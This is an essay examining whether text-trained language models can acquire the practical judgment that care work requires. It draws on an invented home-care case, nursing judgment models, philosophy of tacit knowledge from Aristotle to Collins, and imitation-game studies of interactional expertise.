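# Whether text-trained AI can acquire practical judgment for care work

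## What practical judgment in care work is, and how a language model learns

Practical judgment is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act well in it. Philosophers also call it practical wisdom or, in Aristotle's Greek, phronesis. Care work means looking after particular people, paid or unpaid, through nursing, personal care, counselling or social work. Rules and guidelines leave many of its decisions open, and many who do the work say they learned how to make those decisions on the job. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then train further on examples, ratings and checked answers. Such models write fluently about care, but whether they can also acquire practical judgment is disputed, partly because people mean different things by the question.

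### A client who isn't herself

An invented case makes the parts of judgment easier to tell apart. Dina, a home care worker in England, visits Mrs Hale for forty-five minutes each morning to help with washing, breakfast and tablets. Mrs Hale is 82 and lives alone. On most days she has the radio on and complains about the bins. Today the radio is off and last night's tea is still on the side table. Mrs Hale is slow to answer and holds on to the furniture on her way to the bathroom. She says she slept badly but is fine, and tells Dina not to ring her daughter. Dina's next client can't get out of bed without help and expects her at half past nine. If the office rang now, Dina would tell them that Mrs Hale isn't herself.

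Dina has already noticed the silent radio, which means something only to a person who knows that it is usually on. A substitute on her round might see a quiet old woman and think no more of it. Moore, Glogowska and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition and management of acute functional decline in older people*, interviewed 25 staff of UK care homes about residents who suddenly get worse. Many thought that carers with no clinical training were best placed to spot a change, because they spent the most time with residents. They described such changes as vaguely as Dina did, with phrases like "a bit off" and "not themselves". Nursing-home staff in the focus groups of *Challenges in recognizing and discussing changes in a resident's condition* traced their "gut feeling" to things like a different look in the eyes, fewer smiles or more swearing. Care assistants and nurse aides there had learned to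 recognise these changes at work, because their training covered little of what happens before the last days of life. A home care worker may not know the client at all. Australian workers in *Occupational Violence Experienced by Care Workers in the Australian Home Care Sector* spoke of "going in blind" when nobody had told them a client's history.

Interpreting means working out what the change may signify. A bad night would explain everything Dina has seen, and so would delirium, a sudden confusion that illness, pain or medicines can cause. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, warns staff in hospitals and long-term care that they often miss the quiet form of delirium, in which the person withdraws, responds slowly, moves less and eats less. Many carers would first suspect a urine infection. Staff who spoke to Moore and colleagues commonly did, and many would test the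 urine with a dipstick. The UK Health Security Agency's *Diagnosis of urinary tract infections* (2025), guidance for GPs and other prescribers, advises against dipsticks for most people over 65. By the age of 80, about half of care home residents can have bacteria in their urine without an infection. After ruling out sepsis and kidney infection, the prescriber looks for new pain on passing urine, or for at least two signs from a list on which new confusion or decline counts as only one. If the signs don't suggest a urine infection, a checklist gives other causes of delirium, including constipation, dehydration, medication and a change of surroundings. People have already written down much of the knowledge that interpreting requires.

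Suppose Dina puts the chance of something serious at one in ten. To decide what to do, she still has to weigh what matters: Mrs Hale's wish to keep her daughter out of it, the fright of a trip to hospital, the danger of losing a day if this is an infection, and the client waiting in bed. Carers may also weigh less noble considerations. A senior carer told Moore and colleagues that staff should report any doubt straight away because then "we're covered". Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson, in *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making*, describe a modern account of practical wisdom in which reconciling conflicting values, such as honesty and compassion, is one of four functions. The other three are seeing what is ethically important in a situation, bringing one's emotions into line with it, and keeping in mind an overall idea of a good life.

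Dina then has to act, and she has to take Mrs Hale's views into account. She might make fresh tea and watch whether Mrs Hale drinks it, ask about pain, and say that she would feel happier if the nurse had a look. Mrs Hale can take the same phone call as kindness or as being overruled, depending on what happens in the two minutes before it. Acting also includes getting other people to act. A deputy manager told Moore and colleagues how frustrating it was to have nothing to tell a GP except that a resident didn't seem right. Other staff had learned to start with the resident's NEWS2 score, an early-warning number that combines measurements such as pulse, breathing and temperature. Dina may not have a score to give.

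Dina can learn from what happens next, but only if somebody tells her. Mrs Hale may be back to complaining about the bins on Thursday, or an ambulance may take her to hospital on Wednesday night. Even if Dina hears about it, she can draw the wrong lesson. One obstetric nurse in *Uncovering the tacit*, a study of how such nurses recognise risk, had ordered a blood test at the slightest discomfort ever since handling a severe haemorrhage, though the results were sometimes normal.

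### Tanner's model of nursing judgment

These five parts (noticing, interpreting, weighing what matters, acting with the person, learning from what follows) adapt a model that many nursing teachers know. *Thinking Like a Nurse* (Tanner, 2006) reviewed nearly 200 studies and described clinical judgment in four phases: noticing, interpreting, responding and reflecting. *A National Report on Clinical Judgment Model Use in Prelicensure Nursing Curricula* found that Tanner's was the most common model in use in the US nursing programmes surveyed, though only 9 percent of those approached replied, and only 27 percent of the 234 respondents reported using any model. The five-part version splits "responding" into weighing what matters and acting with the person, because a person, and perhaps a language model, can be good at one and poor at the other.

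The phases overlap. The obstetric nurses in *Uncovering the tacit* often noticed, interpreted and responded all at once, and Dina's fresh tea is likewise both a kindness and a test.

The first of Tanner's five conclusions from the studies is that what nurses bring to a situation influences their judgments more than the objective data do. This can help or mislead them. Dina has spent months of mornings with Mrs Hale, and without that experience she would not notice anything unusual. A care worker who believes that confusion in old people means a urine infection will interpret the same morning differently, and perhaps wrongly. Tanner also found that sound judgment rests partly on knowing the patient's usual responses, that the culture of the ward affects judgment, that nurses mix several kinds of reasoning, and that a breakdown in judgment often prompts reflection.

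A 2022 revision keeps the four phases but, according to *Bridging Theory and Practice in Emergency Nursing*, treats intuition as pattern recognition sharpened by experience. If that is right, a nurse's intuition is less mysterious than the "sixth sense" one care-home manager described to Moore and colleagues, and whether machines can acquire practical judgment depends partly on which patterns they are exposed to.

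### Aristotle's three kinds of knowledge

The idea that judgment differs from both theory and technique goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which separates practical wisdom from scientific knowledge and craft.

Scientific knowledge, in this sense, concerns things that cannot be otherwise, and a person who has it can prove them from first principles. Geometry is the model case. This standard is much stricter than modern science's, and almost nothing in medicine would meet it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* explains that Aristotle also used the word more loosely, for knowledge of what happens for the most part. An example would be knowing that dehydration tends to make old people confused.

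Craft is a reasoned ability to make something, such as a house or health in a patient, and the worth of the work lies in the product. Practical wisdom concerns action, where acting well is itself the aim. Getting Mrs Hale washed and dressed without a fall is mostly craft, while deciding whether to go against her wishes and ring her daughter calls for practical wisdom.

Aristotle insisted that practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. People learn particulars through experience, which takes time, so the young can excel at mathematics but are not expected to have practical wisdom. Aristotle remarked that the young also have no conviction about subjects such as physics, whose starting points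 come from experience too, and "merely use the proper language". Sceptics now say something similar about language models.

Aristotle is less helpful on how people acquire practical wisdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* gives the usual reading, that general rules are not enough and that people need practice in deliberating, feeling and dealing with others. Aristotle also held that nobody can be practically wise without being good. But as Vaccarezza and colleagues point out, he credits "teaching and experience" without saying what kind of either, so his account doesn't settle whether reading about ten thousand cases like Mrs Hale's would count.

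### How developers train a language model

Reading is, roughly, where a language model starts. Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes an error:

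error = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

The error is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 3.9 if it gave 0.02. The training program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

A care note might begin "Client not herself this morning, not drinking, so I rang the", and plausible next words include "office", "GP" and "daughter". To assign good probabilities across many such notes, the model's weights have to capture something about who rings whom and when, so the model can learn regularities of practice that no textbook lists. But the prediction error depends on what the writer wrote, not on whether the writer was right. A note in which a carer blames a urine infection without evidence trains the model just as a sound note does. The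 note also begins only after someone has noticed that the client isn't drinking and decided that this is worth mentioning.

The result of this first stage continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers next train it on written examples of requests with good replies, using the same prediction rule. After that come ratings. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r such that

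probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one, and if reply A leads by 2 points, they should prefer it about 88 percent of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that replies with high scores become more likely. AI models now do much of the rating, using written principles. Unlike prediction alone, ratings include a judgment about which answer is better, so they can teach a model something about weighing what matters. But a rater usually judges only the written reply and never finds out what happened to Mrs Hale.

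In the newest large stage of training, the model tries a problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and a program checks each final answer. Correct answers are rewarded, which makes the kinds of reasoning that led to them more likely. This works very well for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Parts of care have checkable answers too, such as a drug dose, an exam question, or perhaps whether a person went into hospital within the week. But no program can check whether Dina was right to respect Mrs Hale's wish about her daughter.

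"Text-trained" is no longer exact, because current models are also trained on images and sound, which developers convert into the same kind of numerical input as words. Such a model could detect slow speech over the phone, or the cold tea if someone photographed it. Developers also train models to act inside software, where they receive the results of their own steps. This training doesn't include touch, smell or months of mornings in one kitchen, and most of what a model learns about care probably still comes from writing. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model, so a bad outcome on Wednesday doesn't change them by Thursday, though it might change how Dina works. The model can still use whatever is in the current conversation, and some products save notes between conversations.

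### Three claims inside one question

The claim that a language model can acquire practical judgment for care work may mean only that it can describe good practice. If asked what a care worker should do about an 82-year-old who isn't herself, the model would list possible causes, warning signs and people to call. Evidence for or against this claim is fairly easy to collect through knowledge exams, comparisons of a model's answers with guidelines such as those from NICE, and experiments on whether practitioners can tell a model's talk from a colleague's.

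A stronger claim is that a model can judge a written case well. Part of the US licensing exam for nurses tests judgment of this kind, using a six-step scheme that LibreTexts' *Measuring Clinical Judgment within Nursing Practice* sets out: recognise cues, analyse them, prioritise hypotheses, generate solutions, take action, evaluate outcomes. In the textbook's practice case, 16-year-old Toni visits a family planning clinic, and the student has to list the cues relevant to the visit. The answers (Toni's age, the wish to discuss birth control, the wish not to get pregnant) are all in the few lines of case text. Under "taking action", the student marks listed actions as correct or incorrect. So the student sorts cues that the case writer has already picked out and recognises good actions that somebody else has described. This is close to what Aristotle called "understanding", which deals with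 the same matters as practical wisdom but "only judges", while practical wisdom issues commands.

Evidence for the second claim comes from the model's scores on such cases, its agreement with panels of experts and, where someone followed up the real person behind the case, how well it predicted what happened. The last is the most convincing, since experts on a panel can make the same mistake.

The strongest claim is that a model can handle a live case well. The written account of Mrs Hale's morning already includes the radio and the tea. In a live case, the model would have to ask the question that leads Dina to mention them, then tell her something she can use before half past nine. It might advise Dina on her phone, speak to Mrs Hale directly, or read visit notes and alert the office, and success in one of these roles would be weak evidence of success in the others. Testing the claim requires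 conversations with real people or good stand-ins and, above all, trials in working services that compare the number of missed illnesses and needless call-outs with and without the model.

If a model misjudges a written case that gives it all the facts, there is good reason to doubt its judgment in Mrs Hale's kitchen, provided the answer key is sound. Success on written cases is weaker evidence that it would do well there, because the case has already picked out the relevant details and the model doesn't have to act. Live results can also mislead, since a model that told Dina to ring the nurse every time might catch every infection on her round without using any judgment.

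## Philosophical arguments about whether practical knowledge can be learned from words

English speakers say "little old lady", not "old little lady", but few of them could state the rule they are following. Language models also get the order right, though they learned it from text and no programmer gave them the rule. So a model may be able to learn something from written examples even if people can't put it into rules. Most of the famous arguments about practical knowledge concern rules and facts. Philosophers first made them against opponents who thought that intelligence consists of knowing truths, or that programmers could write down everything it requires, so their implications for a machine that learns from examples are not obvious.

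### Ryle's chess player

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule, maxim and trick there is to tell. The opponent might memorise and recite them all and still play stupidly, because they don't think of the right maxim when they need it or can't see how to apply it. A new carer can likewise know by heart that withdrawal may be a sign of delirium and still assume that a withdrawn person in their care is sulking.

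Ryle's main argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the person first considers some truth about how to do it.
2. Considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly. They may, for instance, pick the wrong maxim.
3. So the considering would need an earlier act of considering to make it intelligent, and that one would need another, without end.
4. But people do act intelligently.
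5. So intelligent action doesn't depend on first considering truths, and knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* collects the replies to Ryle's regress argument. Carl Ginet pointed out that people leaving a room turn the knob and push without thinking about doors, yet still use their knowledge that the door opens that way. If people can use a fact without contemplating it, the regress does not arise. Stanley and Williamson built on this reply in *Knowing how* (2001). They argued that only intentional acts need know-how, and that a driver who brakes at a red light need not intentionally contemplate the fact that the light is red. Noë, in *Against Intellectualism*, did not defend Ryle's version but thought that a closely related regress argument succeeds. One later version starts from the observation that applying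 the right maxim can be intelligent even when it is unintentional. This version fits care work better, since Dina noticed the radio without deciding to.

Stanley and Williamson also proposed that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact about some way of swimming, namely that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a pupil can believe an instructor who points to a swimmer and truly says, "that is a way you could swim", yet still be unable to swim. Defenders answer that the pupil must know the fact in a practical way, as something to do, and critics complain that this assumes the know-how it is meant to explain. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the defenders' answer by comparing practical knowledge to a computer program. On her account, people represent a task practically when they break it down into steps they can already carry out.

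The steps a language model can already carry out mostly involve writing words. If Pavese is right, a model could know how to word a call to a GP in much the same sense that a person does. Even an accurate description from the model of how to help Mrs Hale out of the bath would be more like the instructor's pointing.

Even if Ryle was right, his argument gives no reason to think that a model couldn't learn from text to give good advice. In his chess example, the opponent receives maxims and still fails, whereas a language model receives mostly examples. Ryle later wrote that teachers can impart truths but can only "inculcate" procedures, which takes time. Training a model means correcting its predictions slightly, many times, which looks much more like inculcating than imparting. Ryle also regarded giving judgments as an activity in its own right, which people can do judiciously or foolishly.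 His argument therefore implies that good advice is weak evidence of skill at anything except advising.

### Polanyi and the face in the crowd

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, thought that experts can't put everything they know into words. His argument in *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". An article on Polanyi from the reference publisher EBSCO gives the example of a loved one's face, which people can spot in a crowd almost at once without being able to explain how. Polanyi's explanation was that we rely on the particulars to attend to the whole they make up, and that a particular loses its meaning if we turn our full attention to it. A carer who inspected Mrs Hale's eyes, hands and walk one at a time might lose the impression that she isn't herself.

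It is tempting to extend this into an argument about language models:

1. Experts can't tell anyone the particulars they rely on.
2. Text contains only what people tell.
3. So a machine that learns from text can't learn what experts know.

Experts can explain more of what they know than this suggests. The nursing-home staff mentioned earlier could trace their gut feelings to particular changes in a resident. Writers also reveal things they never set out to tell, so the claim about text is wrong too. For example, the phrase "little old lady" shows the order of adjectives even though the writer isn't trying to explain it. Similarly, a carer's notes over several months may show which changes lead that carer to call someone, even if the carer couldn't give the reasons. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher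 Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, the knower has one internal state that explains a whole family of correct performances, and need not be able to state the rule behind them.

Software trained on photographs can now recognise faces, which was Polanyi's own example of something people can do without being able to explain how. But photographs contain the visual details that the software needs, whereas the words "looked unwell" in a care note don't record the colour of Mrs Hale's skin. Polanyi's observation therefore leaves a narrower problem for text-trained models, which is how much of what an expert relies on leaves any trace in writing. Text fully records the order in which people put adjectives, but it probably records very little about the smell of a room or the stiffness of an arm as a carer guides it into a sleeve.

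### The Dreyfus stages and Benner's nurses

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued against the idea that experts use rules at all. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill. A novice follows rules that need no feel for the situation, such as ringing the nurse if a temperature passes a set figure. An advanced beginner has met enough cases to recognise things the rules don't define, such as a withdrawn mood. A competent worker chooses a plan and uses it to decide which facts matter. A proficient worker sees what matters without having to work it out, but still has to think about what to do. An expert usually sees what to do as well. Patricia Benner had already applied an earlier version of the scheme to nursing in *From Novice to Expert* (1984), which drew on nurses' accounts of their own practice and became a standard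 text in nursing education.

As an argument about computers, the brothers' position comes to this:

1. Experts respond to a whole situation by its likeness to others they have lived through, without applying rules to separate features.
2. A computer can only apply rules that a programmer has written.
3. So a computer can't do what experts do.

The computers the brothers had in mind were the "expert systems" of the time. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes how the makers of these systems interviewed human experts and tried to turn the answers into code. The argument was a good one against expert systems, but it fails against language models because nobody writes their rules. A trained model also responds to a new case partly based on its similarity to cases in its training, which is surprisingly close to what the brothers said about experts.

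Even rule-based programs did better than Hubert Dreyfus expected. He predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster, reasoning that grandmasters see the board as a whole while a computer has to search a tree of moves that grows explosively. Collins explains that to beat any human, computers only had to look a little further ahead than before and combine this with estimates of how strong a position was. A machine can therefore match experts' results without using their method. Later chess programs learned which moves led to wins by playing millions of games against themselves. This method works because chess has complete rules and every game has an undisputed result. A morning spent caring for Mrs Hale has neither, so a machine cannot learn to care for her in the same way.

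Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus also thought that learners get past competence only if they care how things turn out and feel their successes and failures. This point applies better to current AI than their objection about rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Hubert Dreyfus accepted that the objection about rules doesn't apply to neural networks, which include language models, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like human needs, desires and bodies. Researchers can test this prediction by giving a model unfamiliar cases and checking whether it groups them as experienced practitioners would. The result would mean most if the practitioners are right, and Benner's descriptions of expert nurses can't by themselves establish that experience makes judgment more accurate.

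### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that writers on tacit knowledge have failed to distinguish three kinds of it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls the simplest kind relational. People leave this knowledge unspoken for no deep reason, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise that the other person needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Collins's examples are the rules of language and the understanding that lets a cyclist ride in traffic.

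Stephen Henry, a doctor, gives clinical examples of all three kinds in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*. In the relational example, a doctor who is running late fails to notice that a patient is annoyed, though the patient could have said so. Henry suggests that a doctor's tone of voice may involve somatic knowledge, because patients can't easily attend to it while they are talking and remembering symptoms. For collective knowledge, he describes a real patient who was satisfied with a new doctor because the doctor was much kinder than the last one. That judgment drew on a shared understanding of what counts as kindness in a doctor, which Henry thinks nobody could turn into a formula. In Dina's work, knowing about the radio is relational, because the office could tell a substitute about it but may forget. Feeling how much of Mrs Hale's weight an arm is about to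 take is somatic. Dina also needs collective knowledge to tell when making a client's tea is kind and when it is taking over.

Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, at least "as far as we can foresee". His case against language models then goes roughly like this:

1. Judging what suits a social situation takes collective knowledge, which nobody can turn into rules.
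2. People acquire it by taking part in a community, and above all in its talk.
3. Language models take no part in that talk and read only what people write down.
4. So they lack this knowledge, except for whatever has found its way into writing.

Whether knowledge can be made explicit does not settle whether it can be learned from words. A physicist can write down the equations for balancing a bicycle, and an engineer could build a machine that uses them, but a child could not learn to ride by reading them. Conversely, the models learned language from text, although language is one of Collins's examples of collective tacit knowledge. Collins grants that they write fluently, because nearly all the writers they learn from do. He also holds that language contains much of a practice, so a person who spends long enough in a group's conversation can come to talk like a member without doing the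 work. He calls this interactional expertise, and experiments can test for it.

His objection therefore depends on which conversations a model has access to. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a radical paper by a physics professor. Although it looked professional, they set it aside because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and its attack on relativity seemed long out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments largely through conversation in small, closed groups that don't include language models. They allow that a model might pick up similar criteria from written sources by chance.

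Their other example shows how the boundary moves. Early builders of one type of laser worked from circuit diagrams and naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench. This required a long lead, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the laser, which allowed a short lead. Only later did people widely understand and write down why this mattered. Care home staff must have a lot of similar unwritten knowledge. They may know that one resident starts swearing a day or two before every chest infection, long before anybody puts it in the care plan. By then, they will have noticed things about other residents that aren't yet written down.

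On this account, a model's knowledge of care would be most reliable where practice is settled and people have written a lot about it, and least reliable where staff have only just worked something out. Collins and Thorne expect models will soon be able to learn from speech as well. They think learning from speech would be dangerous without the boundaries that expert groups keep, and that a model would need something like an apprenticeship to learn much from it. A care provider that recorded its handovers and trained a model on them would weaken the argument, but the recordings would include a lot of private conversation about residents.

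Collins and Thorne go further and suggest that models only seem to reason better over time. ChatGPT failed a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle, a well-known probability problem, in 2023, and models succeeded a year or so later. They attribute the change to people having written about the variant in the meantime or corrected the models by hand. That can't be the whole explanation of progress, because training on problems with checkable answers improves models without any new human writing. Their explanation is more plausible for care, where fewer answers can be checked. What they call overshadowing is also more plausible there. It happens when one standard answer dominates the written record so heavily that a model gives it even when a small detail makes it wrong. If thousands of care notes attribute confusion to a urine infection, a model could easily miss the sentence about the new sleeping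 tablets.

### Character, concern and responsibility

Collins also argues that language models lack a moral compass because they don't learn language as small children do. Children hear their families call a rattle a rattle every time, and Collins speculates that this gives them their first idea of truth, from which a moral sense grows. A language model starts instead with written language, which children meet at school, and is trained on opinions from all over the internet, so developers have to "socialise" it afterwards by rating its answers. As evidence, Collins cites ChatGPT's answer to a question about who he was. It listed six books as his, but one apparently didn't exist and two were other people's books with altered titles.

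That was an early model, and the argument shows only that models acquire their standards in an unusual way. Whether they have any standards depends on how they behave. A follow-up, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts their failures into 13 kinds and gives an example of each. One example shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it does or whether a tired human would do better.

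Followers of Aristotle can make a stronger case, which doesn't depend on the model getting anything wrong:

1. Practical wisdom means acting well for the right reasons, and correct judgments alone are not enough.
2. Acting well in this sense takes concern for the person, feelings that respond to what matters, and responsibility for the result.
3. A language model has none of these.
4. So a language model can't have practical wisdom, however good its answers are.

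Anyone who accepts Aristotle's definition of practical wisdom, and agrees that models feel no concern, has to conclude that models lack it, whatever they score on tests. But that conclusion doesn't predict that models will make mistakes. A nurse who feels no concern for a patient isn't practically wise by Aristotle's standard, even if she gives the right antibiotics and does everything else correctly. Her lack of concern would affect the patient's care if it led her to stop checking for problems sooner or to miss something.

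Feeling might contribute to practical knowledge by helping people perceive what matters. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026), an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, considers future machines that choose their own ethical standards. Yang thinks these machines could meet one of Aristotle's conditions for responsibility, control over what they do, because they could deliberate about goals and means. But Yang thinks they would fail the other condition, knowing what they are doing. In Yang's view, people recognise suffering as important partly because it can pain them, so a machine without feelings would not fully grasp what was at stake.

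Mario De Caro is more hopeful. In an abstract for the University of Gdańsk's 2025 conference *Phronesis in Theory & Practice*, he divides practical wisdom into four skills: moral perception, moral deliberation, moral motivation and the regulation of emotion. AI doesn't have emotions, or not yet, but De Caro suggests that the other three skills would be a strong foundation for artificial wisdom. Including motivation is bold, since a model can learn to write caring replies whether or not anything in it amounts to caring. Researchers could examine Yang and De Caro's disagreement about perception. If noticing suffering depends on feeling, models should tend to overlook suffering that the text only hints at, for example when Mrs Hale says for the third time that she doesn't want to be any trouble.

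If Dina decides not to ring anyone and Mrs Hale ends up in hospital, Dina has to answer to her manager and to the daughter, and may lie awake over it. A model can't take responsibility for a decision in that way. Neither could a robot with twenty years of bedside experience, so this limit bears on who should make the decision, not on whether practical knowledge can be learned from words. Yang concludes that people can't hand moral judgment over to machines that can't bear responsibility, and will therefore have to keep exercising their own. Yang is replying to the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who fear that people will let AI decide and lose their practical wisdom through lack of use. Yang may well be right about what people ought to do, but a carer who has forty-five minutes and a confidently worded answer on their phone might still defer to it.

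### Whether practical wisdom is a single capacity

All this assumes that practical wisdom is a real trait, which a person or a machine might have or lack. In *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom*, Christian Miller is unsure whether it is. Besides the four functions described earlier, philosophers have assigned it others, such as choosing goals and finding the means to them. Miller uses the virtue of honesty to raise three worries. If practical wisdom has so many functions, it is hard to say what honesty itself contributes. The list of functions also seems arbitrary, and there is no obvious reason why a single trait should perform them all. Miller ends by taking seriously the view that no such trait exists. The psychologist Daniel Lapsley reaches a similar position, arguing that psychology already has better-tested concepts for what practical wisdom is supposed to explain.

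In *Phronesis as moral decathlon*, Kristjánsson and Fowers reply by comparing phronesis to a decathlon. They argue that describing each of the ten events separately leaves out something about the decathlon. The comparison partly helps their opponents, since a decathlete's score is just the total from the ten events. But it also shows that someone has to divide the training time between the events, and that muscle gained for the shot put is extra weight to carry in the 1,500 metres.

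Kaldjian, Kristjánsson and McLoughlin (2026), in *Practical wisdom in medicine*, defend practical wisdom as a trait whose several dimensions work as a whole. It integrates goals, a grasp of the context, the moral virtues, deliberation, emotion and motivation, and in medicine it aims at the patient's good. They argue that there is broad agreement on its core dimensions, and they cite evidence from medical practitioners and psychometric data from adults in the United States and Britain. They add that the concept has lasted more than 2,300 years, but its age proves little, since doctors believed in the four humours for about 2,000 years. The evidence from practitioners can show that the idea is useful to them, but Miller could accept this and still regard practical wisdom as a convenient label.

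Psychometric evidence that people who are good at one part of practical wisdom tend to be good at the others would be some reason to treat it as one capacity in people. It would not show that the parts also occur together in a language model, which acquired them in a different way. An employer who finds that an experienced nurse accurately perceives a patient's fear can reasonably expect the nurse to have some sense of what to do next, but would need separate evidence to expect the same of a model.

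The two views have similar implications for testing a model. Suppose a model spots the possible infection, respects Mrs Hale's wish about her daughter and remembers the client waiting in bed, but proposes a plan that would keep Dina in the kitchen until ten. Miller could call this a failure at one job, settling conflicts, while Kaldjian and colleagues could call it a failure of integration. On either view, testing the model on infections, consent and timekeeping separately would not reveal the failure.

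## Experiments on people and models that learn about a practice only through language

Collins's claim that people can learn to talk like members of a group without doing its work is easier to test than most claims about tacit knowledge. A researcher finds someone who has spent years talking with the group's members and checks whether members can tell that person apart from one of their own. Researchers have since given language models similar tests.

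### Interactional expertise

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, define interactional expertise as the ability to speak a "practice language", the language of a particular activity such as playing tennis or detecting gravitational waves. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Practitioners normally have both, but sports coaches who never played and some specialist journalists have only interactional expertise.

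The theory behind these experiments is that a group needs to practise something to develop a language for it, but an individual can learn the language without joining in. Collins imagined a talking lion cub that grew up among people. It would learn to recognise chairs and talk about them, though its knees don't bend the right way for sitting. The human example is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used her case against Hubert Dreyfus's claim that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies, but thought computers still couldn't be intelligent because nobody can socialise them. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks described Madeleine for a different purpose, so the case is weak evidence.

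Their boldest claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that someone with enough exposure to a group's talk, and no practice at all, can become indistinguishable from a practitioner "in any test involving language alone". They think talk teaches an understanding of the practice, though not the practice itself, and that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. If this is true of care work, a person who had talked with carers for ten years could advise Dina about Mrs Hale as well as a colleague could, but couldn't help with the physical care in the bathroom.

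Such a person is the closest human parallel to a language model that has only read about care, but the parallel is loose. The person has a body, has been ill, and has probably helped a relative out of a chair. They also learned by talking with people who could correct them. The model, however, has read far more. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, estimate that the text used to train GPT-3, an early model, would take a person 20,000 years to read. Because of these differences, a model might fail where a person succeeds, or the reverse.

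### Imitation games between people

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with imitation games. In the usual version, a judge types questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's group and one who pretends to, and tries to tell which is which.

Colour-blind people were among the first impostors, posing as people with ordinary colour vision. About 8 percent of men of European descent have red-green colour blindness, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*. They grow up hearing everyone else talk about red and green, so they have a good chance to learn how people with ordinary vision talk about colour. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not tell them from people with normal vision by talking to them about colour.

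Blind people then posed as sighted people in front of sighted judges, while sighted people posed as blind in front of blind judges. The blind impostors did much better. The usual explanation is that blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, whereas few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people. Collins and Evans had not really believed their own hypothesis and ran these games to find where it failed. They were surprised not to find such a point.

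In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) reported a stricter version of the test, with less clear results. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a busy junction, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. The 221 judges read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and said whether each was genuine. They were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Blind judges were best at spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind. But sighted judges also spotted blind people who pretended to be sighted more often than chance, which the researchers had not predicted. The judges couldn't ask questions, so the study tested short speeches more than conversation.

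One blind participant explained that cars going straight ahead in the nearest lane protect a pedestrian from cars turning left. A sighted participant pretending to be blind sensibly mentioned the sound of traffic, the beeping signal and the lines that can be felt with a cane, but not that traffic could protect a pedestrian. Thirty-nine of the judges were mobility specialists, who had helped blind people get around for 13 years on average. They were worse than the blind judges at spotting sighted impostors and better than the other sighted judges, though their lead over the other sighted judges was small enough to be chance. Years of working with blind people may have taught the specialists less than one would hope about how blind people cross a road, but the group was too small to be sure.

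Collins is the best-known person to have passed as an expert in such an experiment. He had spent about a decade talking with gravitational-wave physicists, over coffee and at conferences, but couldn't do their calculations. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how one physicist set seven technical questions for Collins and another physicist to answer. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which, and the other two chose Collins as the real physicist. The test was easier to pass because mathematics was banned, nobody asked personal questions (such as who had supervised the player's PhD), and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style.

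Collins repeated the test in 2015 with new questions and a maximum score of 32. Gravitational-wave physicists gave their colleagues an average of 27 and Collins 25. They gave 19 to astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and 17 to two social scientists who knew Collins's work. When two other social scientists marked the same answers, every group got between 17 and 20, because these markers did not know the subject well enough to tell who else did. A study that asked members of the public to rate a model's advice on delirium would have the same weakness.

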